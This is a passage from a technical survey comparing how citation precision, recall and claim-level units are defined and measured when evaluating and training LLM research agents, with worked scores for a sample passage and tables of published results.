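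Source 2 passes because source 3 is insufficient alone but sufficient with source 2. Source 6 passes for the same reason, and the source about paint still fails. The requirement that the group be insufficient is in the paper's text but not in its formula. Without this requirement, the source about paint would pass, because sources 4 and 5 together support S3.

Every citation that passes ALCE's test should also pass this one, so precision should never fall. Qian and colleagues found that it rose in all 26 comparisons on ASQA and ELI5, with a median increase of about 4.4 percentage points. But on WebGLM-QA, it fell in 10 of 13 comparisons. The program probably differed from the written rule, so these results are weak evidence of how often ALCE rejects useful citations.

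Gao and colleagues collected human judgements that give a better estimate. The program detected 75.6% of the citations that annotators considered irrelevant, and annotators considered 66.1% of the citations it flagged to be irrelevant. For every 100 irrelevant citations, it would therefore find about 76 and wrongly flag about 39 relevant ones. It was better at detecting sentences with insufficient support, with a recall of 82.3% and a precision of 84.2%.

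Gao and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the entailment model's inability to recognise partial support, but some may come from ALCE's formula. When a sentence was fully supported, annotators credited a partly supporting citation even if another source was sufficient alone. The formula rejects such a citation even when the entailment model judges support correctly.

### Accepting partial support: the 2023 study of search engines

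Liu and colleagues relied on human annotators, who could recognise partial support. The annotators decided whether each citation gave full, partial or no support to its sentence. If a sentence had several citations, they also decided whether the sources together supported all of it. The formula for precision is:

precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations, and *F* is the number that fully support their sentence. *P* is the number that partly support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's sources together support all of it and no single source does.

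Their example has the same structure as S2. A sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Both citations count because Liu and colleagues think a system shouldn't lose credit for combining sources. The bridge passage scores 0.60, as under ALCE. With the guidebook added to S2, it scores 4/6 = 0.67, twice its score under ALCE.

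Gao and colleagues recognised that this rule would solve their problem, but they had no model that could apply it. They tried using ChatGPT to judge partial support and got poor results. This is less of an obstacle now because newer evaluations such as MAVIS use language models that label support as partial.

Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat between late February and late March 2023. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators rated from 1 to 5 how helpful and informative each answer seemed. Three annotators judged each of 250 answers, and pairs of annotators agreed at least 82% of the time on every type of judgement.

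| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Engines with more precise citations tended to give less useful answers. The correlation was −0.96, but it rests on the averages of only four engines. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, because copied text nearly always matches its source but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were precise but its answer was largely irrelevant.

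About a quarter of all citations failed the precision test, but some of them may not have been surplus. Source 1 would also fail, because S1 isn't fully supported, yet deleting it would remove the only evidence for the opening year.

### Testing a citation against each claim

When claims inherit their sentence's citations, an evaluator can avoid false alarms by counting a citation as useful if it supports any claim in the sentence. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to summaries of Chinese web search results. It counts a citation as correct if the source supports the whole sentence, or if the source supports at least one of the sentence's claims and doesn't contradict the sentence. DeepScholar-Bench uses a similar definition of precision.

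The table shows which citations each rule accepts.

| Sentence and sources | ALCE | Liu and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: source 1 has only the year | None | None | None | 1 |
| S2: source 2 has the lanes, source 3 the tracks | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| S2 with source 6, which repeats the lanes | 3 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| S2 if source 2 has both facts and source 3 only the tracks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, 3 |
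| S3: source 5 is about paint | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| S3 if source 5 also names the firm | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |

Deng and colleagues' rule is the only one here that accepts every source with relevant evidence and still rejects the source about paint. It fails when a single claim depends on several sources. For example, it would reject all three film pages cited for the total length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy because none supports the total alone, while ALCE would accept them.

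Combining the two methods would handle both cases. The evaluator would apply ALCE's test to each claim, using all the sentence's sources, and reject a citation only if it failed for every claim. This would accept the three film pages and the guidebook and reject the source about paint. However, it would require more calls to the judge, and any mistakes in extracting the claims could affect the results.

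### Whether repeated support is a fault

None of the four rules in the table penalises a source that repeats all of a sentence's support. ALCE allows such citations because they can add credibility, whereas MMLongCite counts a citation only if the sentence needs it. Qian and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the use, and report scores under both ALCE's rule and their own.

Human annotators sometimes remove redundant citations, but they also add sources to sentences that already have some. Xu and colleagues asked annotators to correct the citations in 1,200 answers by keeping, deleting or adding sources, and to give a reason for each change. Of these decisions, 4.5% deleted a redundant citation, 6.9% deleted a misleading one and 6.7% added a source for credibility. The researchers estimated that missing sources lowered the annotators' quality ratings more than surplus ones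 did.

A precision score computed by GPT-4o had almost no correlation with the ratings of whole answers (−0.04), while recall had a correlation of 0.53. This may be because people care little about surplus citations, or because the metric detects them poorly.

The main argument against extra citations is that they take time to check. Liu and colleagues report that annotators needed about four minutes per cited answer, including the time to rate its fluency and usefulness. Repeated support should waste less of a reader's time than a useless source does. If sources 4 and 5 both name the Leeds firm, a reader can stop after opening either one. But if source 5 is about paint, a reader who opens it first still has to open source 4.

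In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that over-citation causes "search fatigue", although their audit doesn't measure fatigue directly. They tested public search engines and deep research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. You.com's agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left about two thirds of them uncited. A check of individual citations would miss these uncited sources, which are a different problem from attaching too many citations to a sentence.

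Their measure of redundancy, "source necessity", is the share of listed sources needed to cover every supported statement. They calculate it with an algorithm for a related problem, so the result may differ from the true minimum. The unit strongly affects this measure because the judge compares each statement with one source at a time. In the bridge passage, sources 1 to 4 are necessary when the statements are claims, so the score is 4/5 = 0.80. When the statements are whole sentences, only source 4 supports a sentence by itself, so the score is 1/5 = 0.20.

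Source necessity was 87.5% for GPT-5's deep research agent and 5.5% for Perplexity's. For Perplexity's agent, 97.5% of relevant statements were not supported by any listed source, so most of its sources were probably unnecessary because they supported nothing, rather than because they repeated one another.

The same audit also measures "citation thoroughness", the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes, which rewards repeated support. Deng and colleagues define citation recall similarly. Suppose three more pages in the bridge passage's source list named the Leeds firm. If each claim counts as a statement, source necessity would fall to 4/8 = 0.50, and thoroughness would be 4/7 = 0.57 if the writer still cited only source 4 for the firm. Citing all three extra pages in S3 would raise thoroughness to 1.00 without supporting any new claim.

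## Which unit gives the more reliable measurement?

The scores given so far for the bridge passage ignore two sources of error: judges make mistakes, and extractors don't all find the same six claims. When the unit is a sentence, most of the error comes from the judge, which has to compare several assertions with several sources at once. When the unit is a claim, the judge has an easier task, but another model has to extract the claims first and may omit some, invent others or lose context. Claims are more reliable only if they reduce the judge's error by more than extraction adds. In published tests, splitting text into claims helped mainly with weak judges and long texts. With strong judges and single sentences, it usually made little difference or made the results worse.

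### What extraction gets wrong

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined texts that a judge had assessed correctly as a whole but wrongly after a model had split them. They describe four types of extraction error, illustrated here with the bridge passage:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | The extractor skips the cost of the bridge. |
| Ambiguity | It writes "It cost £4 million" without saying what "it" is. |
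| Over-splitting | It turns the claim about six road lanes into "The bridge has lanes", "The lanes carry road traffic" and "There are six lanes". |
| Changed meaning | It writes that the bridge cost "at least" £4 million. |

These errors can change the score even if the judge is always right. Claim-level recall for the passage is 4/6 = 0.67. Omitting the unsupported claim about the cost would raise it to 4/5 = 0.80. Splitting the claim about lanes into three supported claims would raise it to 6/8 = 0.75.

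Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that splitting also has no natural stopping point. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York contains one claim about each state, but an extractor could keep splitting and produce "California exists".

The number of extracted claims depends partly on the prompt. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) allows four claims per sentence of the answer, up to a total of ten. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) has no limit and includes the instruction to "prefer recall over precision". A limit of ten may suit short answers, but a report with 300 claims would lose at least 290 of them if the extractor processed it all at once.

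### How much the extractor changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. They extracted claims from the same biographies in several ways and used the same judge to calculate FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Extraction method | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from their own sentence | FActScore |
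|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0 |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3 |
| Nearly the same examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9 |
| New examples, split as finely as possible | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0 |
| Grammar parser, with a model tidying the wording | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1 |

Across the five prompts, the number of claims more than doubled but the score changed by only 2.3 points. The parser lowered the score by about 10 points, partly because it produced claims such as "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to state. GPT-4's biographies ranked first among those of the 12 models with every prompt, but third with the parser, behind ChatGPT's and Alpaca 65B's.

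The examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Rewording the instruction hardly changed the results, but replacing the examples added about 11 claims per biography.

Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any claim that doesn't follow from the sentence it was extracted from. This raised the scores for the five prompts to between 35.6 and 38.0, but the gap between the highest and lowest stayed about the same. The filter removes invented claims, but it can't restore omitted ones or make two extractors split a sentence at the same level of detail.

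In 2025, Metropolitansky and Larson found larger differences. They ran four extraction methods, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Their own method, Claimify, drops sentences with nothing to verify, resolves ambiguous wording, and then extracts the claims.

| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable information captured | Unverifiable information included |
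|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 3.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 73.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 80.5% |

No method is best on every measure. VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful to the text, but they leave out 44% of the information that should be checked. DnD captures the most, but about 3,000 of its claims don't follow from the text. SAFE and DnD also extract most of the opinions and other unverifiable material, which would lower citation recall if it counted as unsupported. GPT-4o both extracted and graded the claims. On a sample of 80, its verdicts on whether a claim followed from the text differed from the researchers' in five cases.

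Lost context is harder to detect because a claim can look complete without it. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a judge might reject it because he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare. To measure such errors, they added as much context as possible to each claim, searched for evidence for the original and expanded versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine. The rate should be lower in a citation check, because both versions are checked against the same fixed sources.

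Earlier methods made more obvious mistakes. *VERISCORE* (2024) reports that FActScore's prompt produced "His notable film credits include The Game" without naming the actor. SAFE added a step to resolve such references and another to remove irrelevant claims, but the second step also removed some claims worth checking. Claimify skips a whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity in any part of it. This avoids misleading claims, but a vague sentence with a bad citation can go unscored.

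### Whether splitting helps the judge

The judge in the APOE4 example accepted a whole sentence although only part of it had support. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports that this error recurred when its model failed to split a statement. Such errors inflate sentence-level recall, and judging each claim separately should reduce them.

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting a text into claims makes verdicts more accurate. They used three extraction prompts and several judges, and combined each judge's claim scores into one verdict on the original text. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported texts and accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50.

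| Judge | Text | Whole text | Split into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia sentences | 54.8 | 52.2 to 56.9 |
| MiniCheck | Wikipedia sentences | 80.0 | 71.1 to 76.8 |
| MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 56.3 to 59.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 57.9 to 67.3 |

Splitting text into claims lowered scores most when the judge was already good. MiniCheck lost between 3 and 9 points on single Wikipedia sentences, and the prompt that produced the most claims caused the largest loss. Better extraction reduced the losses. For GPT-4o-mini, having another model find and correct extraction errors raised the worst result from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the score for whole texts.

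In another experiment, Hu and colleagues joined between one and nine single-sentence statements and had GPT-4o split the resulting text into a fixed number of parts. With one statement, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 with nine parts. With five statements, F1 rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. With two or three statements, which is closer to the content of an ordinary sentence, the best split improved F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03.

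Hu and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Without the errors from searching for evidence, which a citation check doesn't need to do, splitting helps if:

accuracy on claims × (1 − extraction error rate) > accuracy on whole sentences

Suppose a judge is right about 85% of sentences and 94% of claims. Splitting sentences into claims then makes the measurement more reliable as long as extraction spoils fewer than 9.6% of the claims. For a better judge, who is right about 92% of sentences and 95% of claims, the limit is 3.2%. Of the four extractors that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, VeriScore and Claimify would clearly meet the 3.2% limit if the only errors were claims that don't follow from the text, but omissions and lost context also count.

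Other studies also found little benefit for capable judges. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the judge in the table, reports almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy after splitting, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse. Some of the questions were about side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards them.

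These studies probably underestimate how well claim-level units measure citation recall, because they test verdicts on the whole text. If a judge accepts 94% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it accepts all three claims in a fully supported sentence only 83% of the time. Claim-level recall averages the verdicts, so it doesn't require all three to be right. A method can therefore be poor at deciding whether a sentence is fully supported and still estimate the share of supported claims fairly well.

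The evidence given with each claim also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B check rumours from Twitter against news articles. F1 was 0.564 when the rumours were left whole, and 0.627 when they were split and each part came with its own evidence and a correct true-or-false label. When every part came with all the evidence, as under inheritance, F1 was 0.587, which was not a statistically significant improvement over whole rumours.

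The correct labels account for much of this gain. Without them, giving each part its own evidence produced an F1 of 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting. When Qwen3-14B predicted the labels, F1 was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. This suggests that inheritance can hurt performance, but deciding whether a rumour is true differs from checking a citation, and the researchers tested only one model on the whole rumours.

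### A 2026 test with video and audio

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both extraction and scoring. Four models answered 20 questions about videos and cited moments in the picture or sound. The 80 answers contained 600 sentences and 2,045 facts, or about 3.4 per sentence.

The extraction test has 635 examples, each pairing a sentence with a list of facts. Gemini-3-Pro drafted the lists and two annotators corrected them, though Wan and colleagues call the lists human-written. F1 measures the word overlap between the extracted facts and the reference lists. The table compares extracting facts from one sentence at a time with extracting them from the whole answer at once.

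| Extractor | Separate step to resolve pronouns: by sentence, whole answer | Everything in one step: by sentence, whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.0, 77.8 | 77.5, 78.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.4, 79.7 | 77.7, 77.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.8, 80.1 | 78.8, 79.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.3, 74.0 | 78.2, 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.2, 73.3 | 73.0, 69.5 |

The best F1 was 81.8. A correct fact in different words also loses points, so the score doesn't mean that 18% of the facts were wrong. Gemini-3-Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the drafts.

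Wan and colleagues conclude that extracting facts sentence by sentence works better than extracting them from the whole answer at once. This holds for all five models when they resolve pronouns in a separate step, but the three Gemini models did slightly better with the whole answer when they resolved pronouns and extracted facts in the same step. The answers averaged only 7.5 sentences, so the test doesn't show how well a model would extract facts from a long research report in one pass.

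Wan and colleagues also compared two automatic methods with human scores for the 80 answers. In one method, Gemini-3-Pro rated each sentence's citations directly. The other method extracted facts and judged each one against its citations. The table shows each method's correlation with the human scores.

| Score | Rating each sentence | Judging each fact |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Citation precision | 0.54 | 0.65 |
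| Citation recall | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.58 | 0.86 |

These results support using facts less strongly than they appear to. Of the three separate measures, the largest improvement is for coverage, the share of sentences needing a citation that have one, which doesn't depend on extracting facts. The improvements for precision and recall are about 0.1. The human scores were also based on facts, which favours a method that uses the same unit. In addition, the sentence method used ratings instead of verdicts on support, so the comparison, like MiRAGE's validation, changes more than the unit.

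In the same study, Wan and colleagues had five models judge what was verifiable, using three prompts each. The models were more accurate about sentences than about individual facts in 14 of the 15 combinations. They therefore judge verifiability by sentence, which is also cheaper, and extract facts only afterwards.

### Whether people agree more about sentences or claims

No published study appears to measure human agreement for both units on the same answers. WiCE has labels for both, but a program derived the sentence labels from the claim labels. The human validations of ALCE and ALiiCE used different answers.

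The assessments for the 2024 TREC contest cover only sentences. Thakur and colleagues compared human assessors with GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and its first citation. They chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of the pairs. On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. Some of this increase may have come from assessors accepting GPT-4o's label.

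Much of the disagreement involved partial support. GPT-4o chose this label for 36% of the first set of pairs and the assessors for 25%. GPT-4o found no support in 18% and the assessors in 35%. With half marks for partial support, the average score would be 0.64 from GPT-4o and 0.53 from the assessors. If only full support counted, the averages would be 0.46 and 0.41, so half marks roughly double the gap. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed more closely on the ranking of the systems than on individual labels, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 for the rankings.

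A third person judged 537 of the pairs again. Cohen's kappa between this person and GPT-4o was 0.27, compared with 0.07 between this person and the original assessors. These figures come from a study of disagreements, so they may understate how well two people agree on typical sentences. But they show that a single assessor's label is a weak standard for testing a judge such as GPT-4o.

In RAGTIME, a shared task for multilingual reports, a sentence counts as supported only if each of its cited documents supports all of it (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026). The organisers avoid half marks because a partial verdict doesn't show which part of the sentence lacks support. The bridge passage would score 0/4, since S2's sources each support only half of the sentence and S3 also cites the source about paint. The organisers say they still need to investigate how reliable the labels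 are.

Wan and colleagues report 86.1% agreement on whether citations supported individual facts. The 2023 study of search engines found similar agreement for sentences, at least 82%, but the two studies used very different material. Wan and colleagues found only 73.7% agreement on whether a fact was verifiable at all. Support may be easier to judge for individual facts than for sentences, but annotators still have to agree on which facts to check.

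A fair comparison would have one group of annotators judge the answers by sentence and a separate group judge the same answers by claim. Each annotator in the claim group would extract their own claims. If they all received the same list of claims, the study would not measure their disagreements about extraction.

### What each check costs

Consider a report of 100 sentences, each with three claims and two citations. Assume that the extractor processes one sentence per call, that every claim inherits both citations, and that each judge call compares one unit with either one source or both together. The evaluator runs every test, even after a unit has failed.

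Recall requires one call per unit, with both sources together. ALCE's precision test adds one call for each source alone. With two sources, leaving one out is the same as testing the other alone, so the test needs no further calls.

| Measurement | Extraction calls | Judge calls | Total calls | Times the judge reads a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by sentence | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Recall by claim | 100 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
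| Recall and precision by sentence | 0 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Recall and precision by claim | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Checking claims takes four times as many calls as checking sentences for recall alone, and about 3.3 times as many for precision and recall together. If the sources are long, the last column is a better guide to cost, and its ratio is three to one. A separate step to resolve pronouns would add another 100 calls.

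The number of calls also depends on how many claims the extractor finds. In Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, annotators found 4,956 claims in 2,484 factual sentences from Chinese answers, or about two per sentence. At that rate, claim-level recall would take 300 calls instead of 400. At the 3.4 facts per sentence that Wan and colleagues found, it would take about 440.

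An evaluator could save calls by giving the judge all three claims from a sentence at once. The judge would then need only 200 calls for recall and would read sources only 200 times. However, it would again have to weigh several assertions against pooled sources, which splitting sentences into claims was meant to avoid.

Extracting facts by hand is slow even when a model drafts them first. Wan and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 36 seconds per sentence correcting the drafted facts and another 48 seconds resolving their differences. At that rate, the 100-sentence report would take about 2.3 hours before anyone checked a source.

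When comparing systems, it might be better to use the extra calls to check more reports. The 400 calls needed to measure one report's recall by claim could instead measure four reports by sentence. If 70% of the units are supported and all verdicts are independent, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points for the four reports' 400 sentences and 2.6 for the one report's 300 claims. The real difference is probably larger, because claims in the same sentence tend to pass or fail together and so provide less information than independent claims would.

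## How do published training rewards define the unit?

The number of checking calls matters even more in training because every attempt by the model needs a score. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) generated 71,680 reports to train one research agent. At 400 calls per report, as in the claim-level example above, measuring recall alone would have taken almost 29 million calls. *DeepRubric*'s reward needs no extraction calls because the writing model marks the units itself. Other rewards use whole sentences or extract claims once and reuse them for several scores.

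### Points for each sentence and each citation

An early reward of this kind uses the sentence. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's two metrics into points for training Llama-2-7B, a small open model. An answer gains 0.2 points for each sentence that its cited passages together support and loses 0.2 for every other sentence. It also gains 0.2 for each citation that passes ALCE's precision test and loses 0.2 for each one that fails:

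citation reward = 0.2 × (supported sentences − other sentences) + 0.2 × (precise citations − other citations)

| Sentence | Points for the sentence | Points for its citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: year and cost [1] | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| S2: lanes and tracks [2][3] | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| S3: the Leeds firm [4][5] | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| S4: traffic | −0.2 | None | −0.2 |
| Whole passage | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

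S1 loses twice as many points as S4, although S1 has partial support and S4 has none. Deleting the citation to source 1 would therefore raise the passage's total from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the opening year would lose its only source. In ALCE's scores, the same deletion would raise precision from 0.60 to 0.75 and leave recall at 0.50. The reward has this problem because it uses ALCE's precision rule.

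The reward also adds up the points instead of averaging them, so the total depends on length. A passage twice as long, with the same proportion of good and bad sentences and citations, would get 0.4 instead of 0.2.

A third set of points rewards correctness. The answer gains 0.2 for each required item it includes and loses 0.2 for each one it omits. For ELI5 questions, these items are claims from a reference answer, as in ALCE. Huang and colleagues therefore check an answer's coverage by claim and its citations by sentence.

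"Fine-grained" in the paper's title refers to where the points go. The program attaches a sentence's points to its last token and a citation's points to its closing bracket, so the training algorithm can credit each sentence or citation separately. For comparison, Huang and colleagues also tried giving the whole total at the end of the answer. The citation rewards in the rest of this section all give a single total at the end. The unit still affects the report's score, but the training algorithm gets no information about which unit gained or lost credit.

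### One F1 score for each claim

DR Tulu, the research agent introduced in the first section, writes longer reports, and its citation reward gives partial credit. The sources are snippets that the agent found in its own searches, each with an ID. Shao and colleagues calculate the reward in these steps:

1. A program extracts the claims from the report, along with the IDs cited for each one.
2. For a claim with citations, the judge reads all the cited snippets together and scores their support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none).
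3. The judge also scores the same joined snippets as relevant to the claim (1) or irrelevant (0).
4. For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needs one. Support is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, and relevance is always 1.
5. The program combines the two scores for each claim, then averages over all claims.

The formulas are:

F1 of a claim = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance), or 0 if both scores are 0

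citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that are valid

An ID is valid if it belongs to a snippet the agent retrieved. The program counts each distinct ID once, and a report without citations gets 0 for this part.

| Type of claim | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited and partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, with snippets that are relevant but don't support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
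| Cited, with irrelevant snippets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The relevance score has little effect on F1. Snippets that support at least part of a claim are also relevant to it, and if they support none of it, F1 is 0 regardless of relevance. Relevance can change the result only if the judge inconsistently labels the same snippets supportive and irrelevant. The average F1 therefore mostly measures recall, except that partial support scores two thirds instead of half.

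Claims that need no citation get full marks, whereas some evaluators leave them out of the average. Adding "The next section covers traffic" to the bridge passage would raise the average even though the sentence contains nothing to verify.

Suppose each sentence of the bridge passage is one claim, the judge finds partial support for S1, and all five IDs are valid. S1 has an F1 of 0.67, S2 and S3 each have 1, and S4 has 0 because it needs a citation. The average is 2.67/4 = 0.67, so the citation reward is:

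0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80

Citing source 5 does not lower this reward, although that source is only about paint. The judge reads sources 4 and 5 together, and source 4 is enough to make the pair relevant and supportive. Source 5 also passes the validity check, which tests only whether the agent retrieved it. Deleting the citation would leave this reward at 0.80 but raise the 2024 reward from 0.2 to 0.4.

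The validity check guards against invented IDs, but a report in which no claim earned any credit would still get 0.40 if all its IDs were valid.

The formulas don't define what counts as a claim. The paper names the extraction step without defining it and refers readers to the code for details. The developers' announcement, quoted in infoDOCKET's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence Releases Ai2 DR Tulu* (2025), describes the model as wrapping claims in citation tags, so the program may read the units from the tags. For the bridge passage, the reward would still be 0.80 if a program extracted all six claims and each inherited its sentence's citations, because the average F1 would equal the claim-level recall of 0.67.

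### Units that the writing model draws itself

DeepRubric adapts this reward and defines the unit explicitly. The agent puts an opening tag with one or more source IDs before the words that the sources support, and a closing tag after them. The text between the tags is a claim, and any text outside tags is an uncited claim. The agent can tag a whole sentence, as in the calculation above, or part of one, so it chooses the units by which the judge will score it.

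This method avoids extraction errors, but it leaves pronouns unresolved, such as the "it" in S3.

The judge's instructions are looser than the labels suggest:

| Verdict | What the instructions require | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | The sources support most of the information, and the wording nearly matches. | 1 |
| Partially supported | The sources support more than half of the content. | 0.5 |
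| No support | The claim is largely unrelated to the sources, or most of its key points don't match them. | 0 |

"Most" and "more than half" are hard to tell apart. If S1 contained three more facts that source 1 confirmed, four of its five claims would be supported, and a judge could reasonably choose either of the first two verdicts. The original S1 is also borderline because exactly half of it is supported. If the judge chose "no support" for it, the average F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, and DR Tulu's formula would give 0.70 instead of 0.80.

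For text outside the tags, the judge sees the full report and one sentence from it, then decides whether that sentence needs a citation. Under its instructions, concrete facts, numbers and comparisons need citations, so S4 would need one. Introductions, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations do not. A unit of cited text can therefore be any length, but a unit of uncited text is meant to be a whole sentence.

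The formula has only one relevance score per claim, and the prompt has a single field for all the cited snippets, so source 5 again doesn't lower the reward. A caption in the paper does describe the relevance check as covering "each cited snippet", and source 5 could lower the reward if the judge scored the snippets separately.

The largest change is to the part of the reward that DR Tulu gives for valid IDs. Zhu and colleagues replace it with a format score:

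format score = V × M × (0.7 + 0.1 × D + 0.2 × N)

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

| Term | Meaning | Bridge passage |
|---|---|---|
| V | Share of cited IDs that are valid | 1 |
| M | Share of cited spans with at least four words or similar units and 18 characters | 1 |
| D | How well the citations are spread through the report, from 0 to 1 | Depends on how the program measures positions |
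| N | Number of distinct valid sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1 | 5/6 |

The minimum length discourages tagging a single name or number. M is a multiplier, so the format score would fall by a third if one of three cited spans were too short, but the short span would still count as a claim in the average F1. There is no maximum length.

D combines three measures. Forty per cent of the score depends on how much of the report lies between the first and last citations, with full marks at 60% of the report's length. Another 40% depends on how evenly the citations are spaced, and the remaining 20% on how close their average position is to the middle. None of these measures depends on which parts of the report need evidence, so a report with a long factual section and a long personal recommendation would score better on D if it cited sources evenly in both.

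For the bridge passage, the format score is between 0.87 and 0.97, depending on D, and the citation reward is between 0.75 and 0.79, which is slightly lower than DR Tulu's 0.80, mainly because the passage has fewer than six sources.

Under this formula, the citation to source 5 raises N from 4/6 to 5/6, which adds 0.4 × 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.013, to the citation reward if D stays the same. N counts any source that the agent retrieved and cited, whether or not it supports the claim. The cap of six limits this bonus, but it also means that a long report with seven sources gets the same N as one with seventy.

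The citation reward makes up 20% of the total reward. Of the rest, 50% depends on how well the report meets content criteria, 20% on its structure and 10% on the number of searches.

### Testing sources together and separately

A citation to an irrelevant source can lower the reward only if the judge tests sources individually. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, do this while keeping the joint test. They train on questions from DeepRubric and also use tags to define the claims. For each claim, the judge first reads all the cited sources together, then each one alone:

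claim score = harmonic mean of joint support and the share of sources that support the claim individually

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid source references

In S3, sources 4 and 5 together support the claim, but only source 4 supports it alone. The claim score is the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.67. Removing the citation to source 5 would raise it to 1. A tag that is empty or contains only punctuation gets 0.

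The judge's instructions are stricter than DeepRubric's. The judge divides the claim into separate facts and chooses full support only if the sources directly support all of them. If the sources support only some of the facts, the verdict is partial. S1 would clearly be partial, but it is a borderline case under DeepRubric's instructions.

S2 is harder to score because Sources 2 and 3 fully support it together, but each supports only half of it alone. The judge's prompt contains an example with the same structure, in which a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, and each fact has its own source. The correct verdict there is full support for the two sources together and partial support for the first alone. However, the paper doesn't specify whether a source with a partial verdict counts as individually supporting the claim. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that partial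 joint support is worth 0.5 and all source references are valid. It leaves out S4 because the paper gives no rule for uncited text.

| Value of a source that gives partial support | S1 | S2 | S3 | Average | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

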